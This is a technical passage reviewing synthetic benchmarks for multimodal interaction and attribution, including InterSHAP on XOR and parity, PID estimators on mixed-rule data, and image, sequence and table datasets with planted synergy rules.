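The global InterSHAP score averages interactions before taking absolute values. Wenderoth and colleagues chose this order so that opposing effects would cancel and not inflate the score. On balanced XOR, however, it could remove the interaction the score is meant to detect. If v is always the probability of label 1, interactions of +½ and −½ cancel, as the Shapley values for XOR did earlier. The separate contributions are also zero, so the score is zero divided by zero.

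Their results avoid this problem because v is the probability of the class the model predicts. Whichever label is correct, knowing both bits raises this probability from ½ to 1, so the interaction is +½ in every example. The published breakdown for the trained network confirms this. It starts at 0.5, and the interaction adds 0.45.

An implementation must use the probability of the same class throughout the calculation. If it took the highest probability after each replacement, the XOR oracle would return a probability of 1 every time, and masking would appear to have no effect.

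The problem is more serious for models with a single output, such as a predicted price or a risk score. If masking again uses values from other examples, v(1), v(2) and v(none) all have the same average over the dataset, which is the model's average output over random pairings of X1 and X2. The separate contributions therefore average zero, however much the model depends on each modality. The average interaction is also zero if the modalities are independent, which leaves the global score undefined. If they are correlated, the score is either undefined or 100%. With a limited number of draws, a program would still return a percentage, but it could be little more than a ratio of sampling errors. The local score does not have this problem.

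The sign of an interaction is also hard to interpret for a single output. Swift and colleagues, who adapted InterSHAP to survival models, interpret negative values as redundancy between the modalities. XOR is a counterexample, because when the output is the probability of label 1, half of its examples have a negative interaction even though its inputs have no redundancy. Reversing a score so that high values mean low risk also reverses the sign of every interaction.

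### Three and four modalities

Wenderoth and colleagues repeated the experiment with three and four modalities, giving each modality one bit in the synergy dataset. InterSHAP stayed near zero on the uniqueness dataset, at 0.6% with three modalities and 1.2% with four. But on the synergy dataset it fell from 98.0% with two modalities to 88.8% with three and 64.1% with four.

They suggest two causes. The first is that the dataset contains less synergy as modalities are added, because the label is 1 only when exactly one bit is 1, so seeing two 1s is enough to know that the label is 0. The second is that the network learned the rule less well, with F1 scores of 79.2% and 76.4%. They also cannot rule out a contribution from InterSHAP itself.

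It is uncertain whether the first cause applies. The generator's pseudocode combines all the bits with XOR, which for three or more bits is parity. With three bits, the label is then 1 when all of them are 1, and knowing only two of them gives no information about the label. The text and the oracle function instead set the label to 1 only when exactly one bit is 1. The two rules are identical for two bits, so the earlier results are unaffected.

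InterSHAP falls under parity even for a perfect model. The output stays at ½ until every bit is known, when it rises to 1. An interaction between i and j therefore appears only when all the other modalities are already present, and its value is ½. In the formula, this case has weight 1/(2(M − 1)), so

φij = 1/(4(M − 1))

The total change of ½ is shared equally, so each Shapley value is 1/(2M). Subtracting the M − 1 interactions gives

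φii = 1/(2M) − ¼ = −(M − 2)/(4M)

With three modalities, each of the six φij terms is ⅛ and each φii is −1/12. The interactions add up to ¾, which is more than the total change, and the negative φii terms correct the excess. InterSHAP then takes absolute values, which turns the correction into apparent contributions from single modalities. The score is ¾ ÷ (¾ + ¼) = 75%, although no modality has any effect alone. In general, it is

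InterSHAP for exact parity = M / (2M − 2)

which falls towards 50% as modalities are added. Every example gives the same values, so the local and global scores agree. The table compares this with the global score for an oracle that uses the other rule and with the results for the trained network.

| Modalities | Exact parity | Exactly one bit is 1 | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |
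| 3 | 75% | 91.7% | 88.8% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 87.5% | 64.1% |

The networks' scores are not strong evidence for either labelling rule, because the networks were far from perfect. With three modalities, the score is closer to the value for the exactly-one-bit rule, and with four it is closer to the value for parity. Under both rules, even a perfect model would score less than 100%, so part of the fall in score would have occurred however well the network had learned.

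The problem is that the index has terms only for single modalities and pairs, so it has to split a three-way effect among them. Wenderoth and colleagues suggest trying other interaction measures, such as Faith-SHAP and the Shapley–Taylor index. With the current index, anyone using a benchmark with more than two modalities should compare a network's score with the oracle's exact value, not with 100%. Under parity with four modalities, for example, the oracle's value is 66.7%, so a score of 64.1% would be 2.6 points too low rather than 35.9.

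## Products, signs and one rule per example

The HD-XOR generator starts from bits. Other generators start from continuous latent variables, as Liang and colleagues' did, but replace its sum with a rule meant to require both private latents at once. A product seems a natural choice, because knowing one factor gives no information about the product's sign.

### Multiplying two latents

Ma and Yu (2025), in *Explainable Multimodal Regression via Information Decomposition*, used a product to test PIDReg, a regression model that estimates R, U1, U2 and S while it trains. Their generator draws three independent numbers from a standard normal distribution: c, which both modalities share, a, which is private to X1, and b, which is private to X2. One random neural network turns c and a into X1, and another turns c and b into X2. The target is a number instead of a class:

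Y = w_r·tanh(c) + w_u1·sin(a) + w_u2·sin(b) + w_s·a·b + noise

The weights are supposed to control redundancy, the two kinds of uniqueness, and synergy. However, they don't equal each term's share of the target's variance, because the terms vary by different amounts. The product has variance 1, while the sine terms have variance 0.43 and tanh(c) has variance 0.39. The table shows the five weight settings and each term's share of the target's variance before noise.

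| w_r | w_u1 | w_u2 | w_s | From c | From a or b alone | From a·b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 4% | 0 | 96% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 28% | 0 | 72% |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 78% | 0 | 22% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1% | 95% | 3% |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.10 | 1% | 95% | 3% |

Ma and Yu report that PIDReg recovered the order of the components. Its ratio of synergy to redundancy rose with w_s/w_r, and its uniqueness estimates were close to zero when the corresponding weights were zero. They do not expect the estimated amounts to match the weights, since the weights scale latents while PID measures information.

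The estimated synergy probably did not come from the product. PIDReg builds one representation from each modality and uses only their means and their covariances with each other and with the target. With normal latents, a·b has zero covariance with every function of X1, because b is positive as often as negative, and the same holds for X2. If the product is the only term, all four estimates should therefore approach zero as the sample grows. Ma and Yu nevertheless report that synergy dominated in this case, which could result from chance correlations in finite samples.

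The product also mixes synergy with redundancy. It lies between −2 and 2 about two thirds of the time if a = 2, and between −0.1 and 0.1 equally often if a = 0.1. So a gives information about the product's likely size, though not its sign. Without noise, this information is about 0.61 bits. The other factor has the same relationship to the product, so BROJA gives R = 0.61 and no uniqueness, and the rest is synergy. Noise reduces the redundancy but does not remove it.

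Training a model on each modality alone can miss this redundancy. Y has mean zero for every value of a, so a model trained on X1 to minimise squared error predicts zero for every X1. The test has to measure how well a model predicts the whole distribution of Y.

For attribution, the product's output is all interaction, even though some of the information is redundant. If masking replaces a missing latent with its average, zero, the output is zero unless both latents are present, so the interaction is a·b. By contrast, the plain sum A + B has BROJA synergy but no interaction.

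### Products of positive numbers

Ma and Yu repeated their experiment with latents from a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, which are always positive and average 4. A large a now makes a large product likely, and an additive function of a and b explains 80% of the product's variance. The common term is almost constant, because tanh of such values is usually close to 1. Even with w_r = 0.75 and w_s = 0.25, more than 99.9% of the variance before noise comes from the product, unless the generator first centres and rescales the latents.

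With weights of 0.25 on the common term and 0.75 on the product, PIDReg estimated R = 0.31 and S = 0.63, apparently with these skewed latents. Treating a, b and their product as jointly normal gives R = 0.37 and S = 0.79 bits, so the ratio of S to R is similar (2.2, compared with 2.0 for PIDReg). PIDReg may therefore have detected only the kind of synergy that a sum has and missed the part of the product that requires an interaction.

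Ma and Yu also tested BATCH, the neural estimator from Liang's group, on the skewed data. They report that it often reversed the order of S and R and detected components whose weights were zero. But the weights are a poor ground truth here because the product contains redundancy even when w_r is zero, so some of BATCH's apparent errors may be correct estimates.

### Keeping only the sign

The sign of the product does isolate synergy:

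Y = sign(a·b)

This rule is XOR applied to the signs of the latents a and b. Whatever the value of a, b is equally likely to be positive or negative, so both labels remain equally likely. The rule requires each latent to be positive half of the time. Chi-squared latents are never negative, so they would always give the same label.

Ma and Yu tried an intermediate version, sign(a)·b, in which a is −1 or 1. They treat it as synergy, but b alone determines the result's absolute value. The table compares the three rules without noise. The latents are independent and normal, except for a in sign(a)·b.

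| Target | What a reveals | What b reveals | What needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| a·b | likely size | likely size | sign and exact size |
| sign(a)·b | nothing | exact size | sign |
| sign(a·b) | nothing | nothing | the whole label |

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, Montgomery and Tavakkoli (2026), in *BioSync*, applied the sign rule to simulated data from wearable sensors. Their label is the sign of the product of two latent variables, one for heart rate and one for brain activity, and the model receives noisy measurements of both. They report AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. With 360 simulated people, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.534 on the heart features alone and 0.514 on the brain features alone.

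Only the heart and brain features in this scenario are purely synergistic, although the paper describes the whole scenario that way. The dataset also contains ten movement and speech features, each equal to plus or minus 0.283, depending on the label, plus noise with standard deviation 1. These ten features alone allow an AUC of 0.897, so only scores clearly above that are evidence that a model uses the interaction. On average over eight datasets of 360 people, BioSync, a small attention model with a parallel linear path, scored 0.904, and a standard neural network scored 0.953. With 1,440 people, the scores were 0.935 and 0.975.

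Measurement noise leaves the synergy pure but makes it harder to learn. With 1,440 people and noise of standard deviation 0.3, the attention model without the linear path had an AUC 0.092 higher than logistic regression. The advantage fell to 0.004 at a standard deviation of 1.2, and at 2.4 the attention model did worse than logistic regression.

The data also show a weakness of attention weights as attributions. With 1,440 people, BioSync gave all four modalities nearly equal weights, between 0.245 and 0.255, but replacing a modality with its average reduced AUC by 0.069 for heart features, 0.068 for brain features, 0.045 for movement and 0.028 for speech. The first two losses should not be added, because removing either factor destroys the same interaction.

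Seven other scenarios contain direct signals and no deliberate interaction between modalities. They vary factors such as noise, sensor reliability and whether the modalities share one latent. In one, speech carries no information about the label. Removing speech left AUC almost unchanged, but its attention weight was 0.250.

### Mixing rules by counting examples

Instead of adding terms within each label, a designer can give each example a single rule and choose how often each rule occurs. Kontras and colleagues did this in their PID-controlled XOR data. Each modality has 32 numbers, divided into blocks of six for unique, redundant and synergistic signals and a block of 14 for noise. The generator fills everything with standard normal noise, draws a fair label, and selects one source:

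- for a unique source, it writes the label into the unique block of one modality;
- for the redundant source, it writes the label into the redundant blocks of both;
- for the synergistic source, it writes two bits whose XOR is the label into the synergistic blocks, one in each modality.

The generator encodes a bit by drawing four numbers with the corresponding sign and multiplying them by a fixed random matrix. It adds no noise to the result, so an active block always determines its bit.

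This design reveals failures that don't show up in overall accuracy. In one mixture, 45% of examples were unique to X1, 45% were redundant and 10% were synergistic. An ordinary network had 94.4% accuracy overall but only 50.1%, about chance, on new synergistic examples. It had memorised the synergistic examples in its training set. With SynIB, which penalises confident predictions when a modality is partly masked, accuracy on synergistic examples was 87% to 91%, depending on how the mask was chosen.

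Yang, Wang and Hu (2025) used a similar design in *Efficient Quantification of Multimodal Interaction at Sample Level* to test LSMI, which estimates the four quantities for each example. Linear maps turn the hidden signals into long vectors, and Gaussian noise replaces the modality that a unique rule does not use. In a dataset described as ¼U + ¾S, a quarter of the examples follow a unique rule and the rest follow an XOR-like rule. They treat these proportions as the correct answer and report that LSMI's estimates came close to them, while BATCH and CVX, the other estimator from Liang's group, misestimated synergy.

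### When proportions are not amounts of information

The proportions equal the amounts of information only under certain conditions, one of which is that the inputs reveal which rule applies. In the mixtures that Kontras and colleagues tested, either modality is enough to identify the rule, because active blocks are about three times as large as noise on average. The six numbers in each active block are also computed from only four, so they satisfy two fixed linear equations that noise almost never satisfies.

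A simplified case with bits shows what happens otherwise. Half of the examples are unique to X1, and the other half are either synergistic or unique to X2. In the first version, the inputs reveal which rule applies. In the second, fake bits fill the unused positions so that nothing reveals the rule. In the third, X1 always contains one bit that looks the same under both rules, and only X2 shows whether the XOR applies. The table gives BROJA values in bits.

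| Mixture | Rule visible from | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half U1, half S | either input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half U1, half S | X2 only | 0 | 0.189 | 0 | 0.811 |
| Half U1, half S | neither input | 0 | 0.189 | 0 | 0.311 |
| Half U1, half U2 | either input | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Half U1, half U2 | neither input | 0.189 | 0 | 0 | 0.311 |

In the second row, the bit in X1 equals the label in all the unique examples and half of the synergistic ones. Someone who sees only X1 cannot tell them apart and can be only 75% sure of the label, so X1 alone provides 0.189 bits. This could also apply to the data from Yang and colleagues if the same linear map produces X1 under both rules. ¼U + ¾S would then contain 0.05 bits of uniqueness and 0.95 bits of synergy, and an accurate estimator would appear wrong.

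The fourth row fails for another reason. Every example is unique to one modality and the rule is visible, but BROJA gives no uniqueness because each input reveals the label half of the time. *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices* uses essentially this mixture to argue against BROJA and related measures. The paper's own measure works example by example and gives each input half a bit of uniqueness.

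More generally, if the rule is visible and p_R, p_U1, p_U2 and p_S are the proportions, BROJA gives

R = p_R + min(p_U1, p_U2)

S = p_S + min(p_U1, p_U2)

and only the surplus of the more common unique source remains as uniqueness. Kontras and colleagues set p_U2 to zero throughout their tests of different mixtures, so their proportions are correct BROJA values. They would not be if both unique sources occurred.

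### What the logic gates reveal about LSMI

Yang and colleagues also tested the estimators on noisy logic gates. One dataset applies XOR to half of the examples and NOT to the other half, where the label is the opposite of the second input. The table compares the results with those for OR, converted from nats to bits.

| Estimator | OR: R, U1, U2, S | XOR and NOT: R, U1, U2, S |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.31, 0, 0, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0.50, 0.50 |
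| CVX | 0.30, 0, 0, 0.49 | 0, 0, 0.49, 0.50 |
| BATCH | 0.29, 0.03, 0.03, 0.46 | 0, 0, 0.37, 0.55 |
| LSMI | 0.31, 0, 0, 0.50 | 0, 0, 0.48, 0.50 |

For the mixed gates, CVX and LSMI give totals close to 1 bit and U2 close to 0.5, which suggests that X2 shows which rule applies. If both rules used the same two bits and nothing showed which one applied, the total would be only half a bit. If the rule could be identified only from X1 or from both inputs together, U2 would be 0.19.

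LSMI's match on OR is harder to explain. For each example, it defines redundancy as

r = min[h(x1), h(x2)] − min[h(x1|y), h(x2|y)]

where h(x) = −log2 p(x) measures how surprising a value is. For exact bits, the average for OR is 0.56, not 0.31. The noise added to the inputs probably accounts for the difference. If noise determines which input is less surprising, the formula returns the information carried by that input alone, which for OR is 0.31 bits.

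The result can therefore also depend on units. Expressing a continuous X2 in millimetres instead of metres multiplies its values by 1,000, which adds about 10 bits to both h(x2) and h(x2|y). Both minima may then always select X1, and the formula would count all of X1's information as redundant, even if X2 is pure noise. A benchmark for such estimators should therefore include rescaled copies of the same data, since rescaling does not change the correct answer.

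### Varying synergy through correlation

Yang and colleagues also used a dataset in which synergy can be varied continuously. The points in each class are normally distributed, with the same distribution in both modalities. The designer changes only the correlation ρ between X1 and X2 within the classes. Since this leaves each modality's relationship to the label unchanged, BROJA redundancy and uniqueness stay fixed and only synergy changes. They report that the CVX and BATCH estimates followed the trend but got the amounts wrong, while the LSMI estimates stayed close to the calculated values.

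For two equally common classes with means 1 and −1 and variance 1, one modality gives 84% accuracy. With both modalities, the best accuracy depends on the correlation ρ between their deviations from the class mean. It is 85% at ρ = 0.8, 92% at ρ = 0 and 99.9% at ρ = −0.8. Negative correlation helps because the deviations largely cancel when the two modalities are added. At ρ = 1 the second modality adds nothing, so synergy is zero.

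The best predictor is additive at every setting, with log-odds of

2(x1 + x2)/(1 + ρ)

Like the thresholded sum, this dataset can therefore test estimators of BROJA synergy but not whether an attribution method detects interactions.

### A planted shortcut

In clean XOR data, a model that is accurate on new examples must combine the modalities. Real training data may also contain an easier cue that works only during training. Kontras and colleagues reproduced this situation in Spurious XOR. Each modality has 64 numbers, four of which clearly encode its bit, and the label is the XOR of the two bits. In X1, another six numbers form a shortcut:

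shortcut = 1.3 · [β(2y − 1) + √(max(0, 1 − β²)) · noise]

where y is the label and β sets the strength. At test time the generator uses y = 0 in this formula for every example, so the shortcut always points to label 0. There are 300 training examples, 120 for validation and 30,000 for testing. The small training set makes the shortcut more attractive.

On the training distribution, the shortcut alone allows at most 69% accuracy at β = 0.2, 86% at β = 0.4 and 97% at β = 0.6. An ordinary network's test accuracy fell to 50% once β reached 0.6. At β = 1, the network was almost perfect on the validation data, which still contained the shortcut. SynIB reached 100% test accuracy when its mask covered the known XOR signals, 83% when it learned the mask, and 68% with random masks. However, the ordinary network used a learning rate about 33 times as high as SynIB's, so the penalty may not explain the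 whole difference.

The amount of synergy differs between training and test data. At β = 1, X1 alone determines every training label, so the training data contain 1 bit of uniqueness and no synergy, although the XOR rule still holds. In the test data, the shortcut does not help predict the label, and the whole bit is synergy.

A failed network's predictions can show whether it used the shortcut or guessed. If it used the shortcut, it will predict label 0 for nearly every test example, whereas guessing would produce both labels. Test accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two, because both give 50%.

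Spurious XOR can therefore be used to test whether an attribution method distinguishes two models trained on the same data. If a model uses only the shortcut, a correct attribution identifies the six shortcut numbers in X1 and shows no contribution from X2 and no interaction. If a model has learned XOR, a correct attribution identifies the four signal numbers in each modality and an interaction between them. A method that gives both models the same attribution is wrong about at least one of them.

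## Planting the rule in images, sequences and tables

The generators described so far produce vectors of numbers. Other researchers have planted similar rules in pictures, letter sequences and tables, where a model must first learn to recognise the features that determine the label. These datasets are closer to real use, but they also give a model more ways to fail.

### Pairs of images

Dufumier, Castillo Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *What to Align in Multimodal Contrastive Learning?*, built pairs of images from Trifeature, a collection by Katherine Hermann and Andrew Lampinen. Each image shows one of ten shapes, with one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The first image in a pair is X1 and the second is X2. Of the 1,000 possible combinations, 800 are for training and 200 for testing. Each training combination appears in three randomly rotated versions, which gives 2,400 images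 and 5.76 million possible pairs. The experiments use 10,000 of these pairs. Another 4,096 pairs are for testing.

| Task | Question | Stated chance level |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Which shape do both images show? | 10% |
| Uniqueness | Which texture does the first image (or the second) have? | 10% |
| Synergy | Does the first image's texture match the second image's colour? | 50% |

For the first two tasks, the images in a pair have the same shape but different textures. For the synergy task, each texture has a fixed matching colour, such as red for stripes and green for dots. The label is 1 if the second image has the colour that matches the first image's texture.

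If all values are equally common, the shape label has log2(10) = 3.32 bits of redundancy. Almost all of the texture label's 3.32 bits are unique to the first image. The two textures always differ, so the second image rules out one of the ten possibilities for the first, which makes 0.15 bits redundant. The synergy label works like XOR with ten values instead of two. Whatever the first texture is, one colour in ten matches it, so neither image alone helps to predict the label.

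The chance level is given as 50%, although only about one random pair in ten is a match, so always answering "no" on random pairs would be right 90% of the time. Dufumier and colleagues describe a training set of only matches and a test set unchanged from the other tasks. Wen, Dai and colleagues (2026), in an extended version of *InfMasking*, explain that the all-match set is used to train a representation without labels, and that the pairs used afterwards to train a classifier may or may not match. Yarici and AlRegib used equal numbers of matches and mismatches. The original evaluation was probably balanced too, since one model scored exactly 50.0% with no variation between runs, as a constant answer would on balanced data.

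### What the scores measure

These experiments test learned representations, not attributions. The researchers train a network without labels, freeze it, and fit a linear classifier, called a linear probe, to its output. A high score shows that the probe can predict the answer from the representation, but not which inputs a particular prediction depends on.

CoMM, a method by Dufumier and colleagues, makes two altered copies of each image pair, for example by cropping and recolouring the images. An attention layer fuses the features of the two images in each copy. Training makes the fused representations of the two copies more similar to each other than to those of other pairs. It also aligns each image's own representation with the fused ones. The table compares CoMM with simpler methods and later ones.

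| Method | Redundancy | Uniqueness | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Align the two images with each other | 100.0% | 11.6% | 50.0% |
| Also align altered copies of each image | 99.7% | 86.9% | 50.0% |
| CoMM with linear fusion | 99.7% | 81.5% | 50.0% |
| CoMM | 99.9% | 87.8% | 71.9% |
| InfMasking | 99.9% | 90.6% | 77.0% |
| SynCo | 99.9% | 90.2% | 77.6% |
| SynCo with InfMasking | 99.9% | 90.5% | 77.9% |

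In the original *InfMasking*, Wen, Dai and colleagues (2025) hid most of each image's features before fusion and trained the fused representation to resemble the unmasked one. They report a gain of 5.6 percentage points on synergy over their own run of CoMM, which scored 71.4%. SynCo adds the training signal for synergy described earlier. Its lead over InfMasking is too small to rank the two, because InfMasking's score had a standard deviation of 4.2 points across runs.

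*HRIL* (Dai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also reports an improvement on a controlled synergy task. The method averages products of the modalities' representations over a batch of examples and adds a training penalty when a single component dominates the result. Dai and colleagues note that this penalty preserves the capacity to represent synergy but does not itself recover any.

The scores of 50% may not mean that aligning the two images removes synergistic information, as Dufumier and colleagues conclude it does. In the all-match training set, the first image's texture determines the second image's colour, so the images share this information and alignment should favour keeping it. If the probe takes the two representations side by side as input, it is an additive model. Trained in the usual way, such a model scores only 50% on XOR-like labels, even if one representation reveals the texture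 perfectly and the other the colour.

Results from Yarici and AlRegib support this explanation. When a linear map predicted the joint representation from the single-image ones, a probe on the prediction scored 50.0% on synergy. The same probe scored 71.5% when they trained the model with a small transformer instead of the linear map. In that model at least, the single-image representations must therefore have contained the necessary information, and only the step that combined it was missing.

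As with XOR, an additive rule can reach 75% on balanced data. If the textures are numbered from 1 to 10, and the colours are numbered so that each matching pair adds up to 11, the rule "answer yes if the sum is at most 11" is right on every match and half of the mismatches. A probe trained to predict probabilities would not find this rule, so CoMM's 71.9% is still evidence of a joint representation. For a classifier trained another way, only a score clearly above 75% would be evidence of one.

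### Using the pairs to test attribution

The same images could be used to test attribution methods, but a heat map that highlights an object cannot show whether its shape, texture or colour mattered, because all three belong to the same object. A tester who can generate new images could instead change one attribute at a time, for example by drawing the same red star with dots in place of stripes.

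For the synergy task, the oracle function determines the correct attributions exactly. If masking replaces the first image's texture or the second image's colour with each of the ten values equally often, the function's average output is 0.1 whenever at least one of them is masked.

| Pair | Output | Texture of X1 | Colour of X2 | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match | 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
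| Mismatch | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.1 |

The middle columns are Shapley values. The first image's colour, the second image's texture and both shapes should score zero. Checking these scores would reveal a method that identifies the right images but the wrong attributes.

The redundancy task, like the copied bit, has no such key, because a classifier can use either image. A tester could show the trained classifier two different shapes and see which one it predicts, but such pairs never occurred in training, so its prediction might not reflect how it handles ordinary pairs.

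### Markers hidden in letter sequences

Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Tensor Fusion*, used artificial data to test relevance scores directly. Their SYNTHGENE dataset has 10,000 examples, each with ten modalities that are random sequences of 100 letters from A, C, G and T. The generator inserts a seven-letter marker into three of the modalities with fixed probabilities, using one marker for positive examples and another for negative ones.

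A marker determines the label when it is present, and a sequence without one contains almost no information about it. (A given marker appears by chance in only about 0.6% of sequences.) The information in each modality is therefore easy to calculate.

| Modality | Marker inserted | Information about the label | Best accuracy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2 | 20% of the time | 0.2 bits | 60% |
| M4 | 30% of the time | 0.3 bits | 65% |
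| M7 | 50% of the time | 0.5 bits | 75% |
| Each of the other seven | never | 0 bits | 50% |

Their method, InTense, trains a separate network for each modality. A final layer then adds up the weighted outputs of these networks and, if required, products of those outputs. A term's relevance is its share of the total size of the weights:

relevance of term m = ‖w_m‖ / Σ ‖w_k‖

On SYNTHGENE, the relevance scores matched the dataset's design. They rose with the probability of a marker and were very low for the seven uninformative modalities. They also rose and fell with the accuracies of models trained on each modality alone.

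This answer key applies only to averages over the dataset. In an example where M2 contains a marker and M7 does not, M2 determines the label and M7 contributes nothing. A method that explains individual predictions should therefore sometimes rank M2 and M7 in the reverse of their overall order.

Varshneya and colleagues describe these modalities as non-interacting. This is correct for attribution, because the evidence from different markers is additive, but the data still contain BROJA synergy, as thresholded sums do. M4 and M7 alone have 0.3 bits of redundancy, 0.2 bits of information unique to M7 and 0.15 bits of synergy.

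### A three-modality version with an XOR label

In SYNTHGENE-TRI, the label is 1 when exactly one of M1 and M2 contains the marker, and M3 is irrelevant. The two labels are equally common, but the label is purely synergistic only if M1 and M2 each contain the marker half of the time. If M1 contains it half of the time and M2 only 30% of the time, the labels are still balanced, yet M1 alone predicts them with 70% accuracy.

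InTense gave a high score only to the interaction between M1 and M2, as intended. MultiRoute, an earlier method that also scores combinations of modalities, favoured the interaction among all three, as did InTense without its full normalisation.

Varshneya and colleagues say this bias arises because products can reproduce simpler terms. If one number in M3's output is always 1, multiplying by it changes nothing, so the three-way product can replace the product of M1 and M2. InTense prevents this by subtracting averages, which turns any constant into zero. With three modalities, it must also correct for combinations of outputs. If the outputs of M2 and M3 switch between 1 and −1 but are always equal, their product is always 1.

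A high three-way score can therefore accurately reflect where a network does its calculation while giving the false impression that M3 affects the prediction. A tester could check for an effect by replacing M3 with sequences from other examples. If the output does not change, M3 has no influence.

### A shape in an image and a rule in a table

*MultiFIX* (Malafaia, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) pairs a noisy image of a rectangle or circle, varying in size and colour, with a table of 15 columns of random numbers between 0 and 1. A hidden feature of the table, A, is 1 when three particular columns add up to more than 1.5. The label is the XOR of A and the presence of a circle. Although A is a thresholded sum, it uses only the table and equals 1 in half of the samples, so it preserves the synergy between image and table.

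MultiFIX has one network for the image, one for the table and one that fuses their outputs. When trained on the hidden features as labels, the image network reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.982 and the table network reached 0.975, so both features were easy to learn separately. When only the XOR label was available, the results depended on how Malafaia and colleagues trained the model.

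| Training on the XOR label | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image only | 0.509 |
| Table only | 0.500 |
| Both, trained end to end | 0.495 |
| Both, with a pre-trained image encoder | 0.652 |
| The same, with the encoder frozen throughout | 0.778 |
| The same, with the encoder frozen at first and then released | 0.965 |

The pre-trained encoder had learned to compress and reconstruct the images without labels. When it wasn't used, the table network gave nearly the same output for every example, and the image network overfitted to that constant. Malafaia and colleagues suggest that under XOR it is hard to tell which network caused an error. The same image needs opposite labels depending on the table, so the training signals from that image conflict until the table network has learned something useful.

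By contrast, end-to-end training reached 0.995 with only 200 examples on a task with four classes, one for each combination of an image feature and a table feature. That label is the two-bit copy discussed earlier, in which each modality is informative alone, so each network can learn from the start. Even with the pre-trained encoder, the model did not learn the rule when the label was the XOR of two image features and one table feature.

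In the end-to-end XOR model, an attribution that gave the table no importance would be correct, because the table network's output hardly varied. Scoring it against the XOR rule would count it as an error in the attribution method, when the failure was in training. A tester should therefore check the model's accuracy on new examples before scoring attributions.

A well-trained model can still receive a poor explanation. After training, MultiFIX searches for short formulas to replace the table and fusion networks. On the XOR task, the fusion formula reproduced XOR exactly, but the table formula was

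2·x2 + x1 > 1.1

whereas the true rule is x0 + x1 + x2 > 1.5. The formula omits one column and agrees with the true rule only 73% of the time. No formula that uses just two of the three columns could agree more than 79% of the time. A network with a balanced accuracy of 0.965 must therefore use all three columns, and the formula is not a faithful description of it. Malafaia and colleagues do report that accuracy fell when the formulas replaced the networks. They attribute the fall to the limited representation of the features and suggest adjusting the threshold, but no threshold can make up for the missing column.

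## Methods that report unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Shapley values, InterSHAP and InTense assign a single number to each input or set of inputs. Other methods return separate amounts of uniqueness, redundancy and synergy. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) argue that one signed number per pair of inputs mixes these three together, and use three-bit parity to prove it.

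### Pair scores on three-bit parity

Take three independent fair bits whose parity is the label y, and use the oracle function with uniform masking. If any bit is missing, the output averages ½, whatever the other two are:

v(S) = y if S contains all three bits, and otherwise v(S) = ½

For bits 1 and 2, the interaction formula gives ½ − ½ − ½ + ½ = 0 when bit 3 is masked. When bit 3 is present, it gives y − ½ − ½ + ½ = y − ½, which is ½ or −½ depending on the label. InterSHAP is based on the Shapley interaction index, which averages the two cases with equal weight, so every pair scores ¼ or −¼.

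According to the theorem, two other indices, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-SHAP, give every pair zero, but only if they also score the triple. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) scores sets of inputs up to a chosen size k. A set smaller than k gets the interaction it has when everything else is masked, which is zero for each pair here. *Faith-Shap* (2022) criticises this rule because it ignores the larger sets that contain the pair. The scores must add up to the total change in the output, so sets of size k receive whatever the smaller sets don't account for. If k is 2, the three pairs share the change of ±½ and get ±⅙ each.

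Faith-SHAP instead fits its scores to the model's outputs by weighted least squares, with the same requirement on the total. The table shows each index's scores when y = 1, and all signs reverse when y = 0.

| Index | Each bit | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | ⅙ | ¼ | ½ |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | ⅙ | not scored |
| Faith-SHAP, up to pairs | −1/12 | ¼ | not scored |
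| Shapley–Taylor or Faith-SHAP, up to triples | 0 | 0 | ½ |

Aghilar and colleagues conclude that pair scores either erase a three-way effect or spread it over pairs where it does not belong. They describe this as an exact failure for rules whose effects come only from three or more inputs together, not as a universal impossibility.

A third-order score describes parity correctly. In the last row of the table, it assigns nothing to single bits or pairs and the whole effect to the triple. Aghilar and colleagues object that such methods still return one signed number per set, without separate values for U, R and S. But on parity those numbers are enough to reconstruct the output for every subset of bits, and anything else that depends only on these outputs. The practical drawback is that eight inputs produce 92 scores up to triples, compared with 24 values of U, R and S.

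The theorem also concerns the common practice of reading positive scores as synergy and negative scores as redundancy. Half of the parity examples have negative scores even though there is no redundancy, as with two-bit XOR. But if v is the probability of the correct label, every pair scores +¼.

### The smallest, largest and standalone gain

The alternative that Aghilar and colleagues propose, Stochastic Hi-Fi, measures how much each input reduces a model's error. Let L(C) be the average loss when the model receives the true values of the inputs in set C and random background values for the rest. The gain from adding input i is

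gain(i | C) = L(C) − L(C with i added)

The method calculates this gain for every set C of the other inputs, or for a sample of sets if there are too many. The three parts are then

U = smallest gain

R = gain when i is the only input − U

S = largest gain − gain when i is the only input

and they add up to the largest gain. U can be negative, which means that the input makes the prediction worse in at least one context. When the method only samples the sets, it may miss the one with the smallest gain and so overestimate U.

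On parity with squared loss, the oracle is wrong half of the time if any of the three bits is missing, so L = ½. With all three bits, L = 0. Adding a bit lowers L by ½ if the other two are already present and otherwise has no effect, so each bit has U = 0, R = 0 and S = ½.

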